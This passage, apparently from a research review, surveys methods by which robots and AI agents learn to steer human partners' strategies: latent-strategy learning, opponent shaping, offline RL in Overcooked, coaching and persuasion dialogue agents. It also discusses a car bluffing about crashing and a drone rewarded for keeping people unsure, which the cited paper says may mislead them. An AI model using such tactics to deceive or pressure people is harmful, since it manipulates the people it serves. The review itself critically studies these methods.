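The researchers assigned the response rules, so the experiment tested whether the robot could discover a rule and use it, which it did. The experiment provides little evidence about what rules people have when nobody assigns them. The robot also laid out the blocks before the participant built each tower, so it influenced what people did within an encounter, even though in the mathematical model the tower is a strategy carried over from the previous encounter.

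Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, gave people more freedom in a game of tag. Each of 22 people chose where to hide on a circle, moving at most a quarter of the way around each time, and an agent that started with no experience tried to find them. The agent caught people 37% more often with RILI than with LILI. It always started in the upper half of the circle, so it benefited when people hid there. People who ignored the agent would have hidden there about half the time. Over the last 1,000 rounds, people hid in the upper half significantly more often with RILI than with LILI (p < 0.001).

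This is the best evidence from the LILI family that an agent can steer people who choose their own strategies, but it comes from very few people. Each method played 15,000 rounds, about 680 per participant, so the last 1,000 rounds probably came from only two of them. In a second study, 11 people picked coloured blocks while a robot tried to pick the same ones. RILI matched them more often than LILI, which reached for the middle block, the safe choice, 87% of the time. The participants had agreed to stick to one pattern, so the study mostly tested prediction.

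| Method | Scripted partners | People |
|---|---|---|
| LILI | Simulations and a robot air hockey player | One expert, against the version that does not try to influence |
| SILI | Seven simulated tasks | None |
| RILI, block towers | Three simulated tasks, and practice before the study | 18, each told which pattern to follow |
| RILI, tag | None in the study itself | 22, free to choose their own moves |
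| RILI, block matching | Practice before the study | 11, told to keep to one pattern |

Parekh and Losey also consider people whose response rules change while they are working with the robot.

### How willing a person is to switch

A designer can also write down a simple response rule and leave only one number for the robot to estimate. *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, by Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, does this for a person and a robot carrying a table through a door. They can turn the table so that the robot faces either the door or the room. Facing the door is better because the robot's sensor can then detect the way out, but the person doesn't know about the sensor and may prefer that the robot face the room.

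In their model, the person starts with one plan, sees from recent moves that the robot is following another, and switches to the robot's plan with probability α (alpha), which they call adaptability. The robot doesn't know α at first. If it starts by treating the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as equally likely, it estimates a 50% chance that the person will switch. By Bayes' rule, one refusal lowers that estimate to 25%, and a second lowers it to 17%. The robot's planner weighs the value of another attempt against the delay, and the robot adopts the person's plan if the person seems unlikely to switch.

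The copier in the two-target game has an α of 1. Suppose instead that α is 0.25, so the partner moves to B with probability 0.25 after each round in which the robot chose B and they didn't. A robot that always chooses B will then earn an average total of 18.7 over ten rounds, well above the 10 it would get by giving in. If α is 0.05, the average total falls to 5.9. The break-even point is slightly below 0.1, so some persistence can be justified even if the partner isn't very adaptable.

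Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the model online with 69 people, who clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. A slight tilt at the start encouraged them to prefer the worse way. When the person and the robot disagreed, the table did not move. One robot used the model, another always insisted on the better way, and a third had learned the participant's preference by swapping roles with them in training. People were more likely to switch to the better way with the robot that used the model than with the one that had learned their preference (p = 0.036). They also found the robot that used the model more trustworthy than the one that always insisted (p = 0.048), even though the insistent robot got everyone to switch, because they could not finish otherwise. Both p-values are close to the usual 0.05 cutoff, so the evidence is only suggestive.

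Two later experiments tested whether adaptability lasts. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) had 43 people repeat the table task. They expected people who had refused to adapt to trust the robot more after it gave way, and so become more willing to adapt. The results did not support this, so the experiment gives no evidence that a robot can gain later cooperation by giving in early. In the other experiment, with 58 people, those who had refused to adapt in the table task were also less likely to adapt when passing a robot in a hallway. This suggests that α partly describes the person and not just the task, and that a robot might save time by remembering it.

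### Changing what a person believes

People also change strategy because they learn how something works. Someone who steers a robot arm for the first time may not expect it to lag or drift, and will give better commands once they do. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) represents the person's beliefs about the arm as a set of numbers, θ (theta), that changes as the person sees what the arm does. The robot partly controls what the person sees, so it can plan actions that change θ.

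The researchers recorded people learning to use the arm and trained a neural network to predict how θ changes after each observation, rather than assuming a particular learning rule. The training data did not include θ, so the training method assumed that people choose noisily rational actions given their current beliefs. Under that assumption, a θ is plausible if it would explain the person's commands. The researchers also had to simplify the physics and the person's goals to make the calculation feasible.

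The robot then planned with θ as part of the situation. Its reward was higher the closer the person's beliefs were to the truth and the less it altered their commands. In simulation, it corrected people's beliefs faster than they would have on their own, and in most cases it then stopped intervening. It had to keep intervening only when the simulated person learned nothing from small errors.

Twelve people provided the recordings, and ten others guided an arm around four points with hand gestures. The arm followed an equal mix of the person's command and the robot's. At first, the robot exaggerated the arm's drift to make it easier to notice. People's own commands were significantly closer to ideal with the teaching robot than when they practised alone (p = 0.001), but they did not feel that they had performed better (p = 0.689) or understood the arm better (p = 0.299). Tian and colleagues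 suggest that a few minutes was too short to notice a difference. They measured the commands while the robot was still teaching, so people may have been partly responding to its corrections and may have learned less than the scores suggest.

A robot can change what people want even when it isn't rewarded for doing so. In another simulation, a person was steering an arm towards a tray that was already full, and the robot was rewarded for getting the object to an empty tray with little intervention. A robot that didn't account for the possibility that the person could change their mind pulled weakly against them for a while, then stopped. A robot that modelled the person's learning pushed harder at the start, because this changed the person's goal and saved effort later. This influence was helpful because the researchers had assumed that the robot's goal was the better one.

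### Shaping another learner

Game theorists and machine learning researchers study a similar problem in which two programs are both learning. Each program's strategy depends on a set of numbers, which training adjusts to raise the program's reward. In opponent shaping, a program chooses its actions partly for their effect on what the other program learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known method, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*.

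Call the two programs' numbers θ₁ and θ₂ and their expected rewards V₁ and V₂. An ordinary learner, which Foerster and colleagues call naive, adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if θ₂ were fixed. LOLA assumes that the other program is about to take a learning step of its own,

Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂

where η (eta) is the size of the step, and adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its reward after that step. To a close approximation, it moves θ₁ in the direction

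∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The first term is the same as the naive learner's. The second multiplies how much the first program would gain from a change in the other's strategy by how much its own play affects the direction in which the other learns. This second term closely resembles the influence term in Sadigh and colleagues' driving planner, except that it accounts for influence on what the other side learns instead of how it reacts.

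Foerster and colleagues' main test was the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Defecting always earns a higher score in a single round, but both players do better if they keep cooperating.

A simplified version shows what the extra term does. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability *y*, and the agent copies the partner's last move with probability *r* and otherwise defects. Over a long game, the agent averages −2 + 2*y* − *ry* per round and the partner averages −2 + 2*ry* − *y*. For a fixed *y*, raising *r* lowers the agent's average, so a naive learner reduces *r*. Once *r* is below one half, cooperating lowers the partner's average, so the partner learns to defect. If *r* and *y* are both 0.5, the naive term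 is −0.5 and LOLA's extra term is η × 1.5 × 2, or 3η. LOLA therefore raises *r* if η is above one sixth, because copying more often teaches the partner to cooperate.

In the full game, pairs of naive learners nearly always ended up defecting and averaged −1.98 per round. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, and in 81% of cases they learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. When a LOLA learner played a naive learner, the LOLA learner averaged −1.28 and the naive learner it was shaping averaged −1.54. The naive learner still did better than it did with another naive learner, where it averaged −1.99.

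Even among programs, LOLA depends on a correct guess about how the other side learns. *COLA* (2022) points out that when two LOLA programs interact, each wrongly treats the other as naive. *LOQA* (2024) describes several successors meant to fix this and other problems, including one that combines LOLA with a more stable update rule.

The guess is much harder to make with people, because basic LOLA reads the other program's numbers directly and a person has none to read. Foerster and colleagues also estimated those numbers from behaviour, in a game where two programs collect coins and cooperate by leaving each other's colour alone. With estimates, the share of coins that matched the collector's colour fell from about 80% to about 60%, compared with 50% for a program that picks up every coin. The method would still need to know the person's reward and the size of their learning steps. In the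 simplified game, a LOLA program that assumes an η of 0.3 will copy more often, but if its partner's real η is 0.1, the extra copying loses more than it gains from the partner's next learning step.

People may not learn in small steps either. A person can work out what the robot is doing and change strategy completely after one round, although some psychological models describe learning as a series of gradual corrections. When Foerster and colleagues' programs estimated their gradients from play, they used 4,000 games for each update. The table-carrying robot had to judge its partner from a few moves, so a crude model with one unknown number can be more useful with people than an exact derivative.

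*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), presented as the first study of shaping with language models, introduces ShapeLLM, a method in which one language-model agent, the shaper, learns by trial and error how its play affects what another agent learns. Unlike LOLA, the shaper does not differentiate through a formula for the other agent's updates, so it does not need access to that agent's internals. The paper reports that language-model agents can influence each other's learning through interaction alone. However, the shaper still has to practise with a partner while that partner learns, and in this study the partner was another language model.

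## Learning from recorded play to help people who play poorly

An agent that learns to influence people by practising on them takes up a lot of their time, as in Parekh and Losey's game of tag, and could hurt someone if it practised in a real kitchen or on a real road. To avoid such practice, Hong and colleagues recorded a few dozen games between pairs of people, many of whom played badly, and trained an agent on the recordings alone. They wanted it to get a new partner to play better than the people it had learned from.

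### Why a perfect partner leaves nothing to correct

The task was the soup-making game Overcooked, with changes to the scoring that the agent's partner didn't know about. In one version, soup made only from tomatoes earned double. Suppose an onion soup earns 20 points and a tomato soup 40. A partner heading for the onions is about to miss out on 20 points. The agent could stand in front of the onions, but it would lose 5 points by neglecting its own work. If this sends the partner to the tomatoes half the time, blocking the onions gains 0.5 × 20 − 5 = 5 points on average.

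A planner that assumes a near-optimal partner will never block the onions. Its human model predicts that the partner will go to the tomatoes anyway, so blocking would lose 5 points and change nothing. A noisily rational model improves the estimate only slightly. If it gives the partner a one in ten chance of choosing onions, the expected value of blocking is 0.1 × 10 − 5, or −4. Either planner will continue its own work while the real partner keeps filling pots with onions.

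A designer who knew the partner was missing this one fact could write the mistake into the human model. But designers usually don't know what people will get wrong, and Hong and colleagues argue that an accurate simulator is often impractical to build. Recordings of real play already contain people's mistakes and whatever led them to do something better.

### Learning from games that are already over

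In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy from a fixed set of recordings, without trying out actions itself. It treats each game as a series of steps, each consisting of the situation *s*, the action *a* that one player took, the reward *r* and the next situation *s*′. The other player's move is recorded only through its effect on *s*′. A program that learns what tends to follow each action therefore also learns how people respond, and doesn't need a separate human model.

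Q-learning, the basis of the method, estimates Q(*s*, *a*), the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and plays as well as it can from then on. Training moves each estimate towards

*r* + γ × max Q(*s*′, *a*′), choosing *a*′

where γ is the discount factor, 0.99 per step in this study. Rewards spread backwards through these updates. Delivering a soup earns points, so carrying a soup to the counter becomes valuable, and then so does putting the soup on a plate.

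Taking the maximum is a problem when the program can't test its estimates. A neural network assigns a value to every action, including those that nobody took in that situation. Some of these estimates will be far too high, and the maximum tends to select them. An agent that could play would try the action, earn nothing and lower its estimate, but with only recordings, the error remains and spreads to the estimates for earlier steps.

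Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, deals with this by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

α × [log Σ exp Q(*s*, *a*) − Q(*s*, *a*_data)]

The sum covers all available actions, *a*_data is the action in the recording, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the network gives the recorded action a value of 5, another action 4, and an action that nobody tried 9. The logarithm is then 9.02, just above the highest value, and the penalty is 4.02α. If training lowers the 9 to 4, the penalty falls to 0.55α. The agent therefore mostly keeps to actions that the recordings support.

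The agent also has to learn from the recordings a task that nobody in them was playing. Because the recordings show who did what, a researcher can calculate what each step would have earned under a new scoring rule. A delivery that earned 20 points might now earn 40. This relabelling lets researchers use one set of games for several tasks, as long as the recordings show whatever the new rule rewards.

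### How two recordings become one plan

Another of the new scoring rules gave double points when the human partner delivered the soup. The agent learned to put a plate on the counter near its partner before fetching ingredients for the next soup. In one game, the person then dropped the onion they were carrying, picked up the plate and served the finished soup. Hong and colleagues checked the recordings and found that nobody in them had passed a plate this way.

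The recordings contained the parts of this strategy in separate games. In some games, a player picked up a plate by mistake and put it down on a counter. In others, a player picked up a plate and served soup with it. Training on the second kind of game makes the Q-function assign value to having a plate within a person's reach. In the first kind, putting the plate down leads to that situation. Training moves the value of an action towards the value of the situation that follows, so putting down the plate becomes valuable even though it earned no reward at the time. Researchers call this stitching. The CQL penalty allows this new combination because people in the recordings took every action in it.

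The new scoring rule also changes what the agent should do. Suppose people pick up a plate left nearby and deliver the soup 60% of the time, and the agent is certain to earn 20 points if it delivers the soup itself. If a delivery by the person earns 40 points, leaving the plate is worth 24 on average, so the agent should leave it. Under the old rule, a delivery by the person earns only 20, so leaving the plate is worth 12 and the agent should deliver the soup itself.

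Stitching works only if the network treats similar situations in different games alike, since no two games put everything in exactly the same place. Hong and colleagues made this easier by describing each situation with 64 hand-crafted features, such as the positions of the other player and the closest plate relative to the agent. A robot working from camera images would have to learn for itself which situations are alike, probably from many more games.

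The Q-function may also overestimate the effect of leaving a plate for someone else. People in the recordings may have picked up nearby plates mostly because they were already on their way to serve soup. This can't be ruled out from the recordings, because nobody placed the plates at random.

### The test with new scoring rules

For this first experiment, Hong and colleagues used 25 recorded games of 1,200 steps each. In 20 of them, both players followed the standard rules. In the other five, one player earned a small bonus for moving ingredients onto counters, and their partner didn't know about it. The bonus made the play more varied and that player's actions harder for their partner to predict.

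The researchers compared their agent with three others. One imitated all the recordings, another imitated only the ten highest-scoring games, and the third used fictitious co-play, which needs no human data. Ten people who had not been told about the bonuses then played with the agents in two kitchen layouts, one for each new rule. Together they played 30 games of 400 steps for each combination of layout and method.

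The offline reinforcement learning agent had the highest average score in both layouts. According to Science News' *AI learned how to sway humans by watching a cooperative cooking game*, the agent averaged 220 points when deliveries by the person earned double, about 50% more than the best of the other methods. When tomato soup earned double, it averaged 165, about twice as much as the others.

These differences are large, but influence may not explain all of the gain. An agent that had learned the tomato rule could score more just by fetching tomatoes itself, and the agent that imitated every game could not learn that rule. The delivery scores are also ambiguous. If an ordinary delivery earns the usual 20 points, a score of 220 could mean 11 soups delivered by the agent, or five or six delivered by the person. The plate passing is better evidence of influence because it shows the person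 changing course, but it comes from a single illustrated game.

The five games with a counter bonus also make the result harder to generalise. In those games, the researchers paid people to leave things on counters, which is close to what the agent later did. The people moved ingredients rather than plates, so the recordings didn't show the agent's exact strategy. But recordings of ordinary play might contain fewer useful parts, and stitching can't supply missing ones.

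### Working out where the person is heading

Blocking the onions helps only if the person is heading for them. In the earlier example, blocking gains 5 points if they are and loses 5 if they are already on their way to the tomatoes. If both are equally likely, an agent that can't tell where the person is going gains nothing on average by blocking, while an agent that can tell will block only when it helps, which is half the time, and gain an average of 2.5 points.

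For their second experiment, Hong and colleagues therefore added an encoder like LILI's, which estimates the person's strategy, *z*, from recent play. LILI assumes that *z* stays the same throughout an encounter, but here it can change at any step. Training maximises

log d(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *z*) − D(f(*z* | *h*), *p*₀(*z*))

Here f is the encoder, *h* is the recent history and d is the decoder. The first term rewards values of *z* that help predict the next situation. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new estimate of *z* and the estimate one step earlier, *p*₀, discourages the encoder from inferring at every step that the person has changed their mind.

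The researchers simplified the decoder to predict only the person's next action, because in this game a person's strategy mainly affects where they go. They then trained the policy with CQL as before, but gave it *z* along with the current situation.

Hong and colleagues collected 20 new recordings in each of two kitchens where the players could get in each other's way. Tomato soup again earned double. One player knew this, and the other knew only that they were missing some information. The informed players therefore had a reason to steer their partners, and the researchers expected them to try various ways to do so. The experiment tests whether an agent can learn when to use the kinds of influence that people had tried, not whether it can invent new ones, and the researchers don't claim otherwise.

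The agent learned to stand between its partner and the onions, then return to its own work when the partner turned towards the tomatoes. The comparison also included agents trained by plain imitation and by offline reinforcement learning without any history, a version that received the same history but had no separate encoder, and LILI, adapted to learn from recordings and to update its estimate of its partner's strategy during a game. The same ten people played another 30 games of 400 steps with each agent.

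The agents that took the person's behaviour into account did much better than plain imitation and the version without history, and the full method scored highest. Science News reports an average gain of roughly 50% from inferring the partner's strategy. Using the encoder also worked noticeably better than giving the policy the history directly, perhaps because it is easier to learn to predict people before learning to influence them. The adapted LILI did much worse than the full method, though it was working without the fresh trials it was designed to learn from.

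The encoder uses only the last four steps of play, so it captures less than the word "strategy" suggests. Four steps can show which way someone is walking, but not that they have already ignored the agent twice. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes a cooking agent with a longer memory. It sorts possible partners into types and keeps a running score of how well each type predicts the real partner's actions, while allowing for the partner to switch types. The agent tries to adapt to its partner's strategy rather than change it.

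### Did the people change?

Hong and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the higher scores in the second experiment came from people changing what they did. One is a control with a scripted partner that always picked up onions, whatever the agent did. All the methods scored about the same with this partner. If the full method had scored higher with people only because it was better at cooking, it would probably have scored higher with the scripted partner too.

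This is a useful control, but it leaves another explanation open. People vary, and an agent that can tell where they are going can stay out of their way or do the job they have left. It would score higher with people without influencing their choices. This advantage would also disappear in the control, because a partner who does the same thing every time gives the agent nothing to adapt to. A varied set of scripted partners that couldn't be influenced would have been a harder test.

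The other evidence is that pairs scored much more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. The agent changes its behaviour only if the person does, so Hong and colleagues conclude that people were learning to coordinate better. In both experiments, though, some of this gain could arise because the pots are empty at the beginning of a game and nobody can deliver anything yet.

Suppose a pair takes 40 steps to deliver its first soup and then delivers another every 20 steps. It makes four deliveries in the first 100 steps and five in the last 100. At 20 points each, it scores 20 points more in the last 100 steps, although neither player has changed. At 40 points each, the difference is 40. The same calculation for pairs that included an imitation agent would give the amount to subtract from their gain.

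A pair might also improve because the agent adapts. In a study of *CooT* (2025), an agent that adjusts to its partner during play, 36 people each played 32 rounds with a mix of agents, and many said that *CooT* coordinated better as play went on. This explanation doesn't fit Hong and colleagues' agent well, because it has a fixed policy and a memory of four steps.

Scores can also stay flat while people change how they play. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), which presents software for running such experiments, reports that people playing Overcooked with an AI partner delivered a growing share of the soups over repeated games, while the team's score hardly changed. The agent could do most of the work alone, which hid any improvement in the person. Counting who picked up which ingredient and who delivered each soup would measure influence better than the total score. Stefanos Nikolaidis,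 who led the table-carrying studies, told Science News that he wished the paper had better documented how people's behaviour changed.

The evidence that the agents helped their teams is good for a study with ten participants, and the evidence that they did so by changing how people played is suggestive. The study tested only poor play caused by the researchers withholding the scoring rule, which they could have fixed by explaining the rule in one sentence. It doesn't show that the method works on a habit or bias that persists after someone has explained the problem.

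### Partners and coaches

Later work on collaboration has mostly trained agents to adapt to people, often without recordings of human play. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* learned its partner types from games between programs and tested the agent with people online. Half the participants in the *CooT* study chose it as their favourite partner, but an agent can be a good partner without changing what the other person does.

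*Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) is closer to the idea of influence. It rewards an agent for actions that make a teammate more likely to follow up usefully, and applies this to Overcooked kitchens with two, three and four agents. Rewarding the agent directly for handoffs, whenever it puts down an item and a teammate soon picks it up, encourages it to maximise handoffs whether or not they help. The results of that approach varied widely between training runs. Hong and colleagues' agent learned to pass plates without any reward for passing them, because passing led to deliveries.

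Coaching gives an agent a more open way to influence people. *Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a coach that learns from recordings but leaves the task to the team. The researchers recorded 40 people working with a robot teammate on two computer tasks, making 160 recordings per task. In one, the pair had to carry heavy boxes to a truck, and in the other they had to rescue flood victims. Each player could see only part of the scene and couldn't talk to the other. Participants reported where they intended to go, and the coach used 30% of these reports to learn how intentions lead to actions.

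During a new task, the coach infers what each teammate intends and estimates how well the team will do. If a shared plan would do sufficiently better, the coach pauses the task and suggests it, though the person can ignore the suggestion. The coach compares plans using an explicit human model learned by imitation, whereas Hong and colleagues' agent has no such model and stitches recordings together.

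Seo and colleagues tested the coach in a randomised trial with 30 people in each group. Coached teams averaged 90.8 points on the box task, compared with 78.6 without coaching (p < 0.001), and rescued an average of 6.1 victims on the rescue task, compared with 5.3 (p < 0.01). The coach interrupted about four times in each box task and about twice in each rescue. This is stronger evidence of an effect on people than the Overcooked scores, because both groups had the same robot teammate and differed only in coaching. But the coach could see the whole scene, so some of the benefit may have come from information the players lacked, and a simpler coach with the same view might have helped as much.

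None of this shows whether people play better once the help stops. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried to train for that directly in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They recorded 142 people making a series of decisions about exercise prescriptions, with an AI that chose at random among four kinds of support, such as recommending an answer and explaining it, or giving only the explanation. Choosing at random avoids the problem with the plates, because the kind of support doesn't depend on what the person was about to do.

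From these recordings, Buçinca and colleagues used Q-learning to train some policies for accurate decisions and others for how much people learned about the task. They tested the policies in two experiments with 316 and 964 people. The policies trained for accuracy consistently improved it. The policies trained for learning taught people significantly more than the accuracy policies only in the first experiment, and only among people who don't much enjoy demanding thinking. The researchers suggest that the recordings contained a weak signal about learning, and that none of the four kinds of support reliably taught people much. If no available action works well, using offline reinforcement learning to choose the best one won't help much.

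In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) avoided the shortage of suitable recordings by training a drone-racing coach on simulated learners. They wrote rules for how a learner's skill changes after successes and failures, and rewarded the coach for raising that skill. The coach blends an expert program's commands with the learner's and decides how much to help at each moment, sometimes letting the learner fail.

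Thirty-three people flew a simulated drone without help before and after about 40 minutes of coaching. Lap times fell by 27.9% with the new coach, by 11.3% with one that reduced its help on a fixed schedule, and by 6.2% with one that stepped in as little as possible. The improvement with the new coach was statistically significant (p = 0.005), but its advantage over the other two was not (p between 0.09 and 0.16), and each group had only 11 people. Testing people without help before and after coaching is still a better measure of what they learned than a score they earned with the agent's help.

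### Recorded conversations

Offline reinforcement learning suits conversation in some ways, because there are many recordings and a remark that achieves nothing now may make a later one more persuasive. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used 1,017 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give up to $2 to charity. The human persuaders were not very successful. *Refine and Imitate* (2020) reports that the average donation in these conversations was $0.35 and the chance of any donation was 54%.

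Stitching needs some good moves in the data, so the researchers added more. A language model read each finished conversation and suggested what the persuader could have said instead, since missed opportunities are easier to spot after seeing how the other person reacted. A second model, trained on the recordings, wrote the rest of the conversation from that point, and a third step estimated the donation. The agent then learned from the expanded data, which was five times its original size. The drawback is that most of the reactions now came from a model of people, which the Overcooked study had avoided.

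Fifteen people talked with the agents, three times with each. The average donation to the new agent was $0.57, compared with $0.52 and $0.51 for the two closest alternatives. Donations varied so much that the standard error was at least 11 cents, so these differences could easily be chance. With simulated donors, half of them unfriendly or sceptical, the new agent raised $0.85 and the next best $0.64, a statistically significant difference. The study therefore shows that the method is better at persuading a language model, but doesn't show the same for people. The researchers also tested the method on counselling.

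*DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to persuading people to leave their homes in a wildfire. The system learns which of several persuasion styles to use at each turn, and a language model writes the message in that style. Each style is based on recorded conversations, and each of those conversations kept to a single style, so an agent that changes style partway through combines parts of different conversations. The system trains with implicit Q-learning, which, unlike CQL, avoids estimating the value of unrecorded actions at all.

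Zhang and colleagues compared the system with two alternatives. One was the same language model without any recordings, and the other was given relevant examples from the recordings but no choice of styles. They tested all three on simulated residents, then on people playing residents, and finally on a revised simulation.

| Method | First simulation | People | Revised simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
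| Learned choice of style | 17 of 27 agreed to leave | 44 of 54 | 92% |
| No recordings | 22 of 27 | 42 of 54 | 88% |
| Examples only | 21 of 27 | 35 of 54 | 78% |

The method that learned which style to use came last in the first simulation but first with people, where it beat the language model without recordings by only two conversations. The revised simulation produced the same ranking as the human study, but this isn't independent support, because the researchers had revised it in light of the human results and had also improved their system's prompts. The people were also acting, so their houses weren't in danger and they gave up nothing by agreeing to leave.

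For four of the characters, Zhang and colleagues also compared the language models with human operators from earlier studies, in which experimenters had played the residents. The human operators persuaded 89% of residents and the language models 72%. The gap was largest for residents who needed practical help, such as a van driver stranded with elderly passengers. The models tended to promise help in plausible terms without arranging anything definite. They succeeded 77% to 84% of the time when participants behaved as expected, but only 47% to 60% when participants made new demands or departed from the script.

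## Keeping the effect when people adapt to the agent

Someone who meets the same agent many times can work out what it does and plan around it. Many of the experiments described so far were too short to show this. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) looked for this adaptation in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, using a car that planned with a leader-follower model.

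Each participant met the car 36 times, with 12 encounters each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car gained by slowing participants, who scored points for making progress. Forty-five people took part online, where they watched the start of each encounter and chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. Ten others drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The table compares people's first and last encounters.

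| Setting | Online participants | Drivers in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | Passed more often (p < 0.001) | Made more progress (p < 0.05) |
| Intersection | Passed more often (p < 0.001) | Made more progress (p < 0.05) |
| Roundabout | No significant change (p = 0.248) | Made more progress (p < 0.001) |

The car's influence faded within a dozen encounters everywhere except at the online roundabout, where it had little influence from the start. Few people yielded there, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way.

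The drivers had practised until they reached expert-level scores, so better control of the car probably doesn't explain their progress. But they had practised without another car on the road, and the experiment had no comparison with a car that wasn't designed to influence them. Some of their progress may have come from learning to drive around any other car.

### Why a repeated bluff stops working

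The merge game shows one way that influence can fade. Suppose the robot car always starts to merge, and completes the merge if the driver yields. If the driver holds speed, the car keeps merging with probability *q* and causes a crash; otherwise it backs out. A driver who yields gets 1. A driver who holds speed gets 3 if the car backs out and −10 if they crash, which averages 3 − 13*q*. Yielding is therefore better for the driver only if *q* is above 2/13, or about 15%.

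A careful designer will set *q* to zero, but a driver who has never met the car doesn't know that. If the driver starts by treating every value of *q* as equally likely, then after seeing the car back out *n* times, with them or with someone else, they will put the chance that it carries on next time at 1/(*n* + 2). That chance is 17% after four times, so they should still yield, but 14% after five, so they should hold speed. From then on, the car gets 1 per encounter instead of 3.

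### Letting the response rule change

Sagheb and colleagues reported the same experiment again in 2025 and attributed the decline to the car's fixed human model, which predicted the same response to a move however often the driver had seen it. They proposed a model with three parts that change. The physical state *s* is everyone's position and speed. The strategy *z* is what the person is currently inclined to do, such as yield or hold speed. The response rule φ determines how the person's strategy changes in reaction to the robot. This φ is unrelated to the angle φ that describes how selfish a driver is. In the bluffing example, it would be the driver's estimate of *q*.

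The person acts according to *s* and *z*, and the two hidden parts then change:

next *z* = g_S(*s*, *a*_R, *a*_H, *z*, φ)

next φ = g_L(*s*, *a*_R, *a*_H, φ)

Here *a*_R and *a*_H are the robot's and the person's actions. The strategy can change quickly, but the response rule usually takes many encounters to change.

The robot can see *s* and the person's last action, but it must infer *z* and φ. It keeps a belief that assigns a probability to each combination of *z* and φ, and updates it whenever the person acts. It scores each plan by its expected total reward, including the plan's effects on all three parts. Control theorists call this a mixed-observability Markov decision process because the robot observes only part of the state. In the bluffing example, such a planner would predict that backing out makes the driver less likely to yield next time, and might start fewer merges that it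 expects to abandon.

Earlier methods are special cases. Holding φ constant and replacing the belief with a single best guess gives a latent-strategy method like LILI. A robot using such a method also plans as if it were about to learn *z* and φ for certain, so it has no reason to probe. Removing φ and setting *z* equal to the robot's planned moves gives the leader-follower planner, in which the person responds to a plan they can already see and the robot has nothing to infer.

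RILI, the method that Parekh and Losey tested in a game of tag, falls between these and the full framework. It allows response rules to change but treats the changes as random. In training for their block-matching study, the simulated partner had a 1% chance of switching rules between encounters, whatever the robot had done. A robot trained this way learns to recover from a change but not to avoid causing one. Recovery can also be slow. When Parekh and Losey gave simulated partners rules that people had suggested in an online survey, RILI's performance dropped and took about 1,000 encounters to recover.

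The full framework requires a designer to decide what φ should stand for and how it changes, and both choices are hard. It also takes too much computation to solve exactly except in small problems, so Sagheb and colleagues used approximations in their tests.

### Simulated drivers, a drone and a driving simulator

In the highway simulation, the driver began as a follower. The driver started to act as the leader if the car had merged in front in more than three of the last six encounters, and went back to following after a crash. Over 100 encounters, the new planner slowed the driver more than a leader-follower planner did, crashed less and earned more reward (p < 0.001 for each). However, the new planner started with the right kind of model, because its φ represented exactly these two roles. Real drivers may change in ways that φ does not represent.

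For the drone study, which appears in both the 2022 and the 2025 papers, Sagheb and colleagues used a much simpler approximation that looks only one step ahead. They took φ to be the person's belief about what the robot wants, in particular whether it wants to avoid collisions. The robot then maximises

task reward + λ × H(φ)

where H is the entropy of the person's belief and λ sets how much the robot values keeping them unsure. This reverses the probing methods, in which a robot acts to reduce its own uncertainty about the person. The 2022 paper acknowledges that such a robot may mislead people.

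Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower while a drone kept crossing their path. Each person had 25 encounters with a leader-follower drone, which always backed off at the same distance, and 25 with the new drone, which switched at random between a shorter and a longer distance. The new drone spent significantly less time reversing (p < 0.001).

Time spent reversing is an imperfect measure of influence, because it depends on the drone's rule as well as on what people do. A drone that lets people come closer before it backs off may reverse less even if people walk the same way. The study also didn't clearly reproduce the decline. The leader-follower drone reversed for longer in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09).

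The driving study was larger, with 20 people who each drove against three versions of the car. They had 60 encounters with each version, half on a highway and half at an intersection. One car used leader-follower planning, another did the same but added random noise to its actions, and the third used a close approximation to the full framework.

All three cars influenced drivers at first, but only the third kept doing so. Drivers made less progress with it than with either other car in both settings (p < 0.001 for each comparison). It also had fewer collisions at the intersection, though on the highway it collided about as often as the car with added noise. In a survey, participants rated the third car as the hardest to predict and said they changed their driving more in response to it.

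As in Sadigh and colleagues' simulator experiments, the p-values for driving and for the drone's reversing overstate the evidence about people in general. In each driving setting, the tests treated 600 encounters from only 20 people as independent. The drone test did the same with 328 pairs of measurements from 11 people. The survey tests and the test for a decline in the drone study did use one value per person.

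### Trading influence against trust

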